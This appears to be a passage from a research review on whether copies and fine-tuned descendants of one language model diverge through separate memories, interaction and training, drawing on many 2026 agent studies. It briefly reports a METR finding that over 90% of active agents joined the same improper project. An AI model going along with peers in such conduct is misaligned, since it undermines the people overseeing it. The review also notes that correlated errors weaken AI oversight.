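Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, came closer to testing the effect of separate histories alone. They put thirteen copies of Claude Opus 4.7 each on its own identical simulated island, with no contact between them. Each copy controlled a body that could walk, jump, carry and throw, and its island had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and some high platforms. The instructions told it to be curious but set no task. Every hour, the software cleared the copy's context and restored the island, so only the copy's own files carried over.

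Over thirty hours the copies took up much the same activities. They built towers, laid out patterns, invented sports and ran small experiments, and nearly all found that throwing the rock hard enough creates extra cubes. But they combined these activities differently. Eight climbed the Spire, the island's highest point. Twelve wrote down a way of jumping onto platforms. The remaining copy, Agent 12, never got onto a platform and spent most of its time drawing figures on the ground with cubes. Each hour it read the list of its earlier drawings and chose a shape that wasn't on it. This memory kept it from repeating its own drawings, much as listing the earlier names prevented repeats in the sampling experiments, but it could still repeat what another copy had done.

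The notes also gave the copies different skills. Cloos and colleagues gave each experienced copy an hour on set tasks and compared it with new copies whose memory files were empty. The experienced copies got an average of 10.3 objects onto the Spire, and the new ones got 3.5. To check that the notes were responsible, the researchers erased every mention of the rock technique from Agent 2's files. Agent 2 then built an average of two towers instead of six, while its scores on the other tasks did not change. When they erased a note about throwing in mid-jump from Agent 1's files, Agent 1 took 19 minutes to land a cube on the Spire instead of one.

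Some copies recorded false beliefs in their notes, and these beliefs differed from copy to copy. Agent 7, for example, noted that it could not stack cubes reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted this note. This supports the prediction that separate histories lead to different mistakes, but a copy without notes would not have made these mistakes. The false notes lower the error correlation by making some copies worse, as a careless persona does.

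The discoveries are better evidence that separate histories are useful. Six of the thirteen copies found that a throw in mid-jump goes much higher, which the island's designers had not known. If each copy has a 6 in 13 chance of finding this, the chance that at least one of five finds it is 1 − (7/13)^5, or about 95%. An organisation could gain a lot by collecting what its copies have learned, even if no single copy explores reliably.

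Cloos and colleagues did not test the copies on subjects unrelated to the island. They also report that the copies accepted appealing explanations too quickly, a habit that more experience might not fix. For example, one agent decided that the ring flew far because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulation has no aerodynamics. If that habit comes from the weights, every copy will be prone to write appealing but untested explanations into its notes, even if the explanations differ from copy to copy.

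### One society with ten histories

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated society of fifty agents ten times from the same starting point, for about 700 hours in total. The agents all ran on Qwen3.5-122B and had fixed personas but no goal. They could post, send private messages and talk in groups on three simulated platforms, and they wrote their own memories and chose whom to contact. An agent in one run and its counterpart in another are copies with the same persona but separate histories.

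The ten worlds looked alike at the level of the society. Of 37 measures, such as how densely the agents were connected and how often a contact lapsed, 32 were stable across worlds. The criterion for stability was loose, since it allowed a standard deviation between worlds of up to 71% of the average, but for half of the 31 measures that Alisch and colleagues plot, the figure was 17% or less. The five unstable measures were all close to zero, including any preference for partners from the same region.

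In every world, the agents first talked widely and then kept up with only a few partners. Alisch and colleagues counted a pair as lasting if the two were in contact for at least seven hours in a row. About 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs lasted in each world. Some pairs recurred across worlds. Of these, 23 lasted in four or more worlds, compared with about 12 expected if each agent had the same number of partners but chose them at random. Ten worlds run on another model, Llama 4 Scout, showed no such excess. Tests with three other sets of personas didn't either, but each used only five worlds, too few to detect an effect of this size.

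The same counts show how much an agent's history varied between worlds. Alisch and colleagues report how many pairs formed in at least one world (544), at least two (174), at least three (56) and so on. A pair that forms in k worlds is shared by k(k − 1)/2 of the 45 possible pairings of worlds. This gives 395 shared pairs in total, or an average of 8.8 for any two worlds. Each world had an average of 80.6 lasting pairs, so a lasting pair from one world had about an 11% chance of also forming in another given world. An agent that started again with the same weights and persona would therefore lose about eight in nine of its lasting partners. If partners were random, the chance of a pair forming again would be 9% if agents kept their number of partners, and 7% otherwise.

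This does not show that the agents came to think differently, because whom an agent talks to also depends on the other 49 agents. Comparing an agent's answers to the personality tests with those of its counterpart in another world would be a better measure, but Alisch and colleagues do not report that comparison. Still, as with the urn, individual paths varied a lot while the averages hardly moved.

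### Swapping memories between agents

To compare the effects of memory and persona, Alisch and colleagues added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to another run of the world. They gave its memory to twenty ordinary agents, which kept their own personas. In the reverse swap, they combined the authoritarian persona with each ordinary agent's memory. They scored all the agents on 105 measures from a set of personality tests. The table shows the average distance from the centre of the ordinary population, on a scale where 1 is the authoritarian agent's most extreme score.

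| Persona | Memory | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.19 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.57 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.90 |

Alisch and colleagues found that swapping in either the donor's memory or its persona moved an agent about 60% of the way toward the donor, with memory having a slightly larger effect. However, the agent with the authoritarian persona had written the authoritarian memory, so the memory carried some of that persona. All twenty swaps also used the same donor, in one world and on one model. A less extreme donor might have moved the other agents much less.

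Swapping two agents' memories in a running world changed one agent's social life much more than the other's. The researchers exchanged the memories and conversation histories of two ordinary agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, but left their personas unchanged. With Leonard's memories, Jacquelynn sent 1,148 messages in a day, 37% of them to Leonard's former partners. Without the swap, it sent 53. Leonard, with Jacquelynn's memories, did not take up Jacquelynn's contacts. It now sent private messages, as Jacquelynn had, but still wrote only to Mary, its lasting partner, whose posts it still received through the accounts it followed. Mary stopped writing to Leonard and started writing to Jacquelynn.

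These large differences between copies with identical weights fit the argument that context matters, but they are differences in how the agents behave, what they do and whom they know. Alisch and colleagues did not give the agents problems with right answers, so we can't tell whether a transplanted memory would change which mistakes an agent makes.

### Narrower copies and a wider group

Memories about one subject can affect an agent's work on another. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored preferences such as thriftiness or impatience in agents' memories, then gave them tasks where those preferences did not apply. Across all eight models, the agents chose worse tool settings in 38% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. Copies with different memories would therefore handle an unrelated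 task differently, as the case for drift predicts, but the differences in this study were mistakes.

Memory also narrows the range of what one copy says. Tan and colleagues took histories from real conversations with chatbots and asked 1,000 open-ended questions on related topics. Across six models and five memory systems, the entropy of ten answers to the same question was about 34% lower than without memory. For a group of copies, though, total entropy has two parts:

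H(all answers) = average H(one copy's answers) + I

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much an answer reveals about which copy gave it. Suppose eight copies without memories each spread their answers evenly over the same four ideas. Each copy has an entropy of 2 bits, and so does the group. If each copy's notes then lead it to always give one idea, and no two copies give the same one, each copy's entropy falls to 0 but the group's rises to 3 bits. If the notes instead lead every copy to always give the same idea, both entropies are 0.

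Tan and colleagues measured only the first part, because each set of ten answers used one memory. Their result is bad news for someone who relies on a single assistant. For an organisation with many copies, the effect depends on whether the copies' notes differ. Copies that read the same papers and run similar experiments may well write similar notes.

### Agents that run for months

*OpenLife* (2026) followed six agents through about 70,000 turns from April to June 2026 and measured how well they could be told apart from embeddings of what each one produced. The agents were barely distinguishable in early April, became most distinct in mid-May, and were still much more distinct in June than at the start. But in conversation with each other, they remained almost indistinguishable the whole time. *OpenLife* attributes the growing differences to the agents' concerns and behaviour, not to stable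 personalities. Only two of the six ran on the same Claude model, and another two shared a Gemini model, so the overall figure doesn't show how much two copies of one model diverged.

The social network Moltbook is a much larger but less controlled case. In early 2026, it had more than two million registered AI agents that could keep memories. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that the agents' posts stayed varied and that individual agents hardly adapted to feedback or to those they talked with. Li, Li and Zhou suggest that how an agent changes over time depends mainly on its model or initial prompt. The agents used many models and prompts, so their variety is weak evidence about identical copies. But how little they adapted suggests that months of experience need not change an agent much.

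In the AI Village, a public experiment, agents running on models from several companies work for months and manage their own memory files. AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* says this process builds character. The contents of the agents' memories differed, but when the organisers told them to improve their memories, they all arrived at nearly the same design: a short file to read at the start, an archive on the code-sharing site GitHub and an inventory of the archive's contents. AI Digest says they did so independently, although they could talk to each other.

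### Storing experience in parameters

So far the notes have been text that fixed weights must interpret afresh each time. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, also stored experience in a small set of extra parameters for each agent. Their system, LifeMem, uses an adapter, which adds a correction to some of the model's weight matrices:

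W(agent) = W(base) + (α/r) × B × A

B and A are long, thin matrices with a width r of 8, and α scales the correction. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, the adapter has about 65,000 trainable numbers instead of 17 million. The base weights stay frozen, but the agents no longer process text identically, so they are lightly fine-tuned descendants of the base model.

Wang and colleagues built agents to imitate 100 people from a British survey that questions the same respondents year after year. After each of fifteen waves, they updated each agent's adapter with its person's new life events and also stored the events as text. They then compared the diversity of the agents' answers with that of the real people's answers. The table shows the difference in entropy between the two, scaled so that the highest possible entropy is 1. A smaller difference means the agents' diversity is closer to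 that of the real people.

| What the agent had | Llama | Ministral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demographic profile | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Random life events | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| The person's own events, retrieved as text | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| LifeMem (text and adapter) | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

The adapters helped on all three models, but on Qwen the gain over text alone was small enough that it could be due to chance. Text alone gave 62% to 90% of the improvement over a demographic profile. Even random events gave 29% to 44% of it, so a fair part of the gain may come from agents having different notes, whatever the notes contain. A sizeable gap from human diversity remained in every case. The experiences came from real people's lives, so the experiment shows how well an agent can absorb differences from outside, but not whether copies would produce them on their own.

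### Clearing, summarising and merging memories

If a copy's history exists only as text, deleting all of it returns the copy to its original state. Agent 2 would have to discover the rock technique again, and Agent 7 would lose its false belief. With a system like LifeMem, someone would also have to reset the adapter.

Resetting only part of an agent's state can leave much of the change in place. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) replaced an agent's cautious self-description with one that favoured quick, confident answers and let it build up notes. Its decisiveness, as scored by a judge, rose from 2.0 to 7.0. When Tallam restored the original self-description but kept the notes, the score fell only to 5.4, so 68% of the increase remained. The test used one small model and five tasks, so the exact figure means little.

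Clearing memory doesn't necessarily make a group more varied, either. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that in conversations between several models, removing memory increased the variety of words but reduced the variety of meanings. Without a record of what they have said, the models may repeat the same ideas in new words.

Summarising is harder to judge. The agents in the AI Village condense their notes whenever the file grows too long, and each time the same weights may drop more of what they rate as unimportant. A summary may keep a conclusion but lose the observations behind it, so a later reader can't check the conclusion and copies can't pool their evidence as Bayes' rule requires. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, a copy that saw its whole history gave answers about as varied as one with no memory at all. Answers narrowed with memory systems that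 select or condense. The largest drop was with mem0, which extracts short facts from conversations and cut entropy by 47%.

On the other hand, summaries can remove facts that are out of date. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tested agents on facts that had changed since the agents first recorded them. With summaries, scores ranged from 0.80 to 1.00 across models and subjects. When agents searched their original notes, scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.95, because some models failed to tell the old version from the new one. However, *ContextEcho* (2026) found that summarising a long programming session did not reliably reverse a model's drift from its usual manner.

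Merging two copies' memories can preserve the skills of both. *MemRL* (2026) combined notes on operating systems with notes on databases and found almost no interference, because retrieval selected only the notes relevant to each task. But the copies lose their differences from each other. Once every copy has the same store and retrieves from it in the same way, the term I in the entropy formula falls to zero, even if the merged store is richer than any of the originals.

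The method of merging memories also matters. In *RSIAgent* (2026), agents work in parallel but update a common memory one at a time. Each agent receives the lessons that earlier agents added, then decides which of its own to keep. This should reduce duplicates, but it also makes later agents' choices depend on earlier agents' lessons.

In *CoMem*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) warn that a shared memory fills with unreliable notes and gradually erases the agents' specialities. Their system gives each agent a private memory and moves a note to the shared memory only after the agent has used it several times with at least average results. The system did better than no memory in all eight combinations of task and team design tested. G-Memory, an earlier system with a shared memory, did worse than no memory in five of the eight. But the tests measured success on tasks, not how different the agents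 remained, so unreliable notes alone could explain G-Memory's poor results.

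## What happens when copies read each other's work

Copies can also read each other's work in progress, on a shared forum or in a group conversation, so that one copy's output becomes part of another's context. This can make the group more varied or more uniform. A copy that sees a colleague testing batteries can turn to solar panels instead, or it can find the colleague's plan plausible and stop looking for another.

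Whether a model imitates or departs from the earlier text it reads depends partly on its instructions. When Kirsten and colleagues listed the names a model had already used and told it to avoid them, it produced many new ones. Without such an instruction, the next answer tends to resemble the earlier text.

### Dividing the work

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Forty-five agents got the same prompt and a forum where they could coordinate. Those running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. They built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of search, although nobody had assigned these roles.

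Agents that worked alone, each on a preassigned part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. These lone agents had been told to search the core directories, but about half of the flaws the connected agents found were outside them. Within those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The forum's apparent advantage may therefore come mostly from the freedom to search anywhere. The connected agents found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the lone agents found.

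Identical copies have particular trouble dividing work. If ten copies read at the same moment that nobody is studying batteries, all ten may start on batteries. In one of Anthropic's tests, 30 agents came online together to build a computer game, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents that could talk to each other had to make something impressive, and over half built either compilers or ray tracers (programs that draw realistic images). Copies can respond differently to the same forum only if something first makes them differ, such as a staggered start, a random number, or a rule like Carlini's, which let only one agent reserve each task.

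Different roles don't guarantee independent judgment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents, most of them running the same model, took on different roles, yet over 90% of those already active in the group joined the same improper project.

### How an early answer narrows later ones

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model's context already contains an answer to the question. The researchers presented the answer either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. When the answer was wrong, strong models such as GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 38% worse on problems about geometric shapes and 40% worse on programming problems. Repeating the mistake five times instead of once lowered performance by at least another 14%. Even wrong answers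 picked at random, which the models would rarely have given on their own, could mislead them.

Correct answers in the context also narrowed the range of solutions that models tried. For five programming problems, the researchers rewrote a working solution to use a different method, such as recursion in place of dynamic programming, and put it in the context. Models tended to repeat that method, although other solutions were possible. Five problems is a very small sample, but answers to open-ended requests similarly became less varied.

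None of these tests involved a second copy, and another copy's forum post might influence a model less than its own earlier reply does. But the test with five repeats resembles a forum where five copies have all posted the model's most common mistake. This is likely to happen because the copies share weights, and a sixth copy could easily take the posts for independent confirmation.

Agents can also settle too early on which peer to rely on. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent delegated 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the agent could see both peers' records so far. GPT-5 and two older models usually committed to one peer within a few rounds, and in many runs they stayed with the worse one. In further tests, telling agents to balance exploring with using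 what they knew often worked worse than picking peers at random.

### Preferences that appear only in groups

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 copies of one model played a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen copies each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy saw only its own last five games, and its prompt didn't mention a wider group. With all four models tested, the groups came to agree on one letter, and so did groups of up to 200 copies.

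Because the game rewards matching, the agreement is weak evidence about research, but the choice of letter is more informative. In a version with only Q and M, a copy of Llama 3.1 with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, showing no detectable preference. By its third game it chose M 56.3% of the time, and the groups went on to favour M. The preference came from reacting unevenly to failure. A copy that had failed first with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while a copy that had failed first with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time.

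Testing a single fresh copy would not have revealed this preference. It affected the whole group because every copy had it, and each copy that chose M made M more successful for the others. The same could happen with a slight preference for one research method. But the winning letter varied from run to run, so separate groups could settle on different conventions.

Copies that always played the other letter could also overturn a convention. The share needed ranged from 2% (one copy in a group of 48) to 67%. In an illustrative run in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), six committed agents out of 24 replaced the established convention within 162 interactions. Models that reached agreement in that study did so 2 to 28 times faster than the classical mathematical model of the game.

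Barrie and Törnberg argued that the models in the original experiment may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that every model they asked took the prompt to describe a game with one partner. The best strategy for that game is to keep the first letter that works. If the copies had rigidly followed that strategy, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed. This is a good reply to the claim that the models followed a memorised script, but it doesn't show that copies would converge as readily on a task that doesn't reward agreement.

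### Groups that write research proposals

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied a task closer to research. Small groups of agents, usually three copies of DeepSeek-V3, discussed a topic in AI for several rounds and then wrote one proposal. Each kind of group did this 50 times for each of 20 topics. The researchers compared five structures:

- a plain group with no leader or separate roles
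- a senior expert who directs two collaborators
- first-year PhD students working as equals
- experts from different fields
- a hierarchy of senior, mid-career and junior researchers

They measured diversity with the Vendi score:

V = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The λ are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between the proposals, each divided by the number of proposals. They add up to 1 and take the place of the shares p in the entropy formula. V is therefore an equivalent number of distinct proposals, ranging from 1 for fifty identical proposals to 50 for fifty completely unrelated ones. When human experts judged which of two sets of proposals was more diverse, the score matched their judgment 87% of the time.

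The plain groups without a leader were more diverse than the leader-led groups at all three temperatures tested.

| Temperature | No leader | With a leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.39 | 2.79 |
| 0.7 | 3.09 | 2.29 |
| 1.0 | 3.45 | 2.79 |

The transcripts suggest why. Collaborators began turns with phrases such as "Building on" in about 61% of the leader-led sessions, and began by disagreeing in fewer than 1%. In one session, the leader assigned neuroimaging and its limitations, and the final proposal was about neuroimaging for memory and decision-making disorders. By contrast, in a group of students discussing causal reasoning, one asked how to check causal assumptions in real data, a question nobody had raised before.

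But some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent with the table. A separate comparison with mixed models implies a score of about 1.66 for the plain leaderless groups, below the 2.29 for leader-led ones. The leader-led groups also scored higher when the proposals from all 20 topics were pooled (6.9 to 5.6), although the pooled score partly reflects differences between topics. The student groups, which also had no leader, scored higher than the leader-led groups on both measures (2.75 to 2.29 and 8.1 to 6.9). But they had different personas too, so the effect of a leader is less certain than it appears from the table.

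In some groups, every member wrote a first contribution without seeing the others' and only then joined a discussion. Their final proposals were less diverse than those of groups whose members could read everything from the start. Chen, Tong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that blind writing protects diversity, and these groups did start out more varied than ordinary discussions. With senior personas, the diversity scores were 2.67 for blind writing and 3.13 for full sharing, and full sharing scored higher on all 20 topics. With student personas, there was no reliable difference. With GPT-5.1, the scores were 2.53 for blind writing and 2.82 for full sharing, but only 1.66 for an ordinary discussion.

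One possible explanation is that the score compares proposals from different groups, which never read each other's work. Suppose each copy, working alone, picks idea A 60% of the time and idea B 40% of the time. If everyone in a group follows the first speaker, 60% of groups will propose idea A. If three copies write blind and then go with the majority, 65% of groups will propose it, and with fifteen copies 79% will. Blind writing would then keep the members of a group different at first but make the groups' final choices more alike. The study didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, an organisation that wants variety should keep the blind drafts as well as each group's final choice.

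Increasing group size from three agents to seven raised the average score only from 3.09 to 3.32. Using three different models (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4) raised the student groups' score from 2.75 to 3.40, which suggests that shared weights limit variety. However, there was no such gain in a smaller run on five topics.

### Two copies with nothing to do

The effect of contact is easiest to see when copies have no task and nothing else to read. For the 2025 system card of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had two copies of the model talk freely. Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* reports that 90% to 100% of the conversations quickly turned to consciousness or the copies' own existence. The copies then thanked each other and used spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss"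 attractor state.

Later measurements found different themes in other models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises tests with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. The most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Claude Opus 4 (35%), performativity for Claude Opus 4.6 (46%), and the conversation itself for Claude Haiku 4.5 (50%). The figure for Opus 4 may be lower than in the system card partly because it seems to include only conversations whose main topic was consciousness.

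Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the original pattern to a game of Chinese whispers with AI art, in which a model copies a picture, then copies the copy, and so on. A small bias in each step can compound into a large change. For example, if each reply raised the odds of talking about consciousness by 20%, thirty replies would raise them about 240-fold. A user who asked one question would hardly notice such a bias.

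Copies doing research would probably not converge, because experimental results and documents keep bringing in outside information. They are more likely to converge in long discussions without new evidence, such as debates about which project to start.

### Working apart before sharing

Copies could instead work separately and pool their results later. A simple model shows what they might gain. Suppose each copy runs its own experiment to decide between two hypotheses, and each experiment has an independent 70% chance of pointing to the right one. The copies announce their conclusions in turn. Each weighs the earlier announcements against its own result and flips a coin if they balance.

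If the first two copies agree, the third will side with them whatever its own experiment showed, and so will every later copy. Economists call this an information cascade. The group ends up right only about 75% of the time, however many copies join. If nine copies recorded their own results before reading anyone else's and then took a majority vote, they would be right 90% of the time. They could also reach 90% while sharing continuously if they posted their experimental results along with their conclusions.

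The model assumes independent experiments. If all nine copies misread the data in the same way, working apart won't correct the mistake, though it will keep contact between them from adding to their agreement.

None of the studies above gave identical copies the same task and budget while changing only the point at which they could read each other's work. The Decoder reports that an Anthropic research system, in which a lead agent gives sub-agents separate parts of a question, did 90.2% better than a single Claude Opus 4 agent. This comparison shows the benefit of using a team, but not whether keeping its members apart contributed to that benefit.

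On balance, the evidence favours having copies work separately at the start, while they are choosing approaches or forming judgments. The tests of pigeonholing show that one early answer can strongly influence later ones, and the nine Claude researchers who shared a forum settled on a few approaches unless people gave them separate directions. Sharing makes more sense once copies have committed to different approaches and have tools, test results or failed attempts to pass on. Running both kinds of team may also help, since in the search for security flaws each found some that the other missed.

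Agents that hold different facts can fail to combine them through discussion. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. After discussion, a majority chose correctly in about 85% of cases with Claude Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. When copies have worked separately, giving all their notes to one fresh copy may therefore work better than having them discuss the question and vote.

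## Fine-tuned descendants of one base model

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike personas, assignments and notes. This is partly why Trammell expects AI teams to eventually become more diverse than human ones. An organisation could, for example, train one descendant on chemistry and another on accounting. Whether they would also make different mistakes depends on how far training moves them from the base model and whether it moves them in different directions.

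### What training adds to the weights

If θ0 stands for the base model's weights, a descendant has the weights

θ = θ0 + Δ

where Δ contains one change for every weight. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, use this difference (with the sign reversed) to check which model another one came from. They describe the child as inheriting some of its parent's knowledge and altering or forgetting the rest.

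Training builds up Δ in many small steps. In the simplest method,

Δ = −η × (g1 + g2 + … + gT)

Each g is a gradient, the direction that would raise the model's error on a batch of examples fastest, so each training step moves the weights the opposite way. The learning rate η sets the step size, and T is the number of steps. The data therefore largely determine the direction of Δ, and longer training tends to make Δ larger. The seed affects smaller matters, such as the order of the examples.

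The training method restricts what Δ can be. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains only small adapters, like those that stored life events in LifeMem. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Reinforcement learning can't reinforce an approach the model never tries, so it mainly strengthens approaches the model already uses at least occasionally.

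Trainers often keep Δ small so that the model doesn't lose its other abilities. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) combined the predictions of several adapters trained on one base model. This helped, but each extra adapter added less than the one before. Two common precautions, stopping training early and penalising departures from the base model's predictions, kept the adapters' predictions close to those of the base.

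### How far a descendant moves

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ:

KL(p, q) = Σ p log2(p / q)

Suppose a base model begins 90% of its proofs by contradiction and 10% by induction, and a descendant uses each method half the time. With the descendant as p and the base as q, the divergence is 0.5 × log2(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log2(0.5/0.1), or 0.74 bits. It would be zero if the two models had the same preferences. In terms of Bayes' rule, it is the average evidence that one of the descendant's proofs gives about which model wrote it. (Swapping p and q gives 0.53 bits, so the order matters.)

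Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated this divergence for many pairs of models. They used 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, with an average length of 972 bytes (a byte is roughly one letter of English). For each pair, they compared the probabilities that the two models gave to every passage. The estimate depends on how much the gap between those probabilities varied from passage to passage.

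| Models compared | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Small models trained from scratch with different seeds | about 0.1 |
| A fine-tuned model and its base | 0.40 |
| A model before and after rounding its weights to 8 bits | 0.44 |
| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two random models from all types | 2.2 |

All the figures except the first are medians, and the fine-tuning median comes from 66 pairs. The distance between a typical fine-tuned model and its base is less than half the distance between two random models of the same type. Rounding the weights, which companies do to save memory, changes a model slightly more than fine-tuning does, yet nobody would expect the resulting copy to contribute new ideas. The models with different seeds were even closer together. They shared no trained weights but did share training data, which seems to have mattered more for how they handled ordinary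 text.

The estimate behaves like a squared distance, so we can work out roughly how far apart two descendants are:

D(siblings) = D1 + D2 − 2c√(D1 × D2)

D1 and D2 are their divergences from the base, and c is the cosine of the angle between their changes, which is 1 if the models moved in the same direction, 0 if their directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. If both divergences are at the median of 0.40, unrelated changes put the models 0.80 apart, which is not much less than the divergence between two random models of one type. If c is 0.9, they are 0.08 apart, far closer to each other than to their base. Even opposite changes would put them 1.6 apart, less than the 2.2 between random models from all types.

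These distances can miss differences in judgement. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the verdict of a 972-byte safety report, from 95% "safe" to 95% "unsafe". That change adds 3.8 bits, but averaged over the whole report it comes to 0.004 bits per byte, a hundredth of the median for fine-tuning. A descendant that learned only a different writing style could easily score higher. Kishino and colleagues did not test whether other kinds of text give distances on the same scale. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also points out that KL divergence does not adjust for accuracy, so it is a poor measure of whether two models share mistakes.

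### How long ancestry stays visible

Traces of the base model survive more than one round of fine-tuning. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 455 models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They compared the models' responses to unfinished sentences and looked for candidates whose responses were unusually similar to those of a given model. When the 50 candidates included both that model's parent and its grandparent, the method found both in 96% of cases and named only 2.1 candidates on average. Too few models had three known ancestors to test a longer line.

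In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) tried the harder task of working out which model descended from which. They built 25 small family trees by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on tasks such as summarising and translation. Fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its training examples, and its descendants keep some of this increase. The main method used this increase to identify the correct parent 74% of the time with the original examples and 56% with new examples of the same tasks. Guessing would give about 17% in most of the trees. Comparing the models' weights directly recovered every link, but not which model in each pair came first.

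It was much harder to tell what an intermediate ancestor had learned. The ancestor's task could be identified in 22 of 24 cases using the original examples, but in only 11 using new ones. The descendants had inherited some familiarity with particular examples but showed much less advantage at the task itself. An organisation could therefore recognise two specialists as relatives without learning whether they would judge a new experiment alike.

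Siblings may also resemble each other because their trainers make similar choices. A study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face found that siblings tended to be more alike than parents and children (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*). For example, descendants often listed fewer languages than their parents and had shorter documentation. If behaviour followed the same pattern, c in the formula for siblings would usually be above 0.5. However, the study compared the models' descriptions, including their licences, languages and intended tasks, not their behaviour. Developers who use the same software to write documentation will produce similar descriptions even if their models behave differently.

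### Whether descendants share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, random choices would have matched 12.7% of the time. For two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different architectures, the estimated rate was about 40%. Sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture added 7.6, so most of the agreement above chance was present even between models that shared neither.

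These figures may understate the effect of a shared base, because two models can share an architecture but not starting weights. On another leaderboard, a Llama model that Meta had adapted to handle images gave the same wrong answer as a related text-only model 97% of the time, compared with an average of 60% across all pairs. But a Google model and one from the company Writer matched 99.9% of the time, though they have no publicly stated relationship. Company names therefore don't reliably predict which models will agree.

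Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) ran a more direct test in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had AI judges choose the better of two replies and checked the choices against trusted labels. Two judges were trained from the same Qwen model with the same reinforcement learning, and differed only in their training seed. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. If the errors of every pair of descendants correlated at 0.375, any number of descendants would be worth at most 2.7 independent judges. At 0.24, the limit would be 4.2.

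Specialists might do better than this, since these two judges learned from the same data. Reinforcement learning alone lowered the average correlation only slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, across three base models with two prompts each. These judges were right only about 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and random mistakes lower the correlation. Three leading models from different companies were right 92% of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.56. A fair test of shared weights would have to compare descendants with separately trained models of similar accuracy.

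Descendants fine-tuned on different data still depend on their base in some respects. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on each of four text-classification tasks. Error rates on the three tasks about sentiment or emotion were correlated across the base models. The correlation was weaker for the fourth task, sorting news by topic, which is less similar to the others. A weak base therefore tends to produce weak specialists in related fields. But each task had its own questions, so the study can't show whether two specialists would fail on the same question.

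Older research suggests that a model's original training affects its errors more than a final round of fine-tuning does. *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (2022) compared text classifiers that had used different data in pretraining, the long first stage of training. The classifiers reached similar accuracy but often disagreed about particular examples. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) found that models' errors became less correlated as their training methods diverged, and that changing the dataset had the largest effect.

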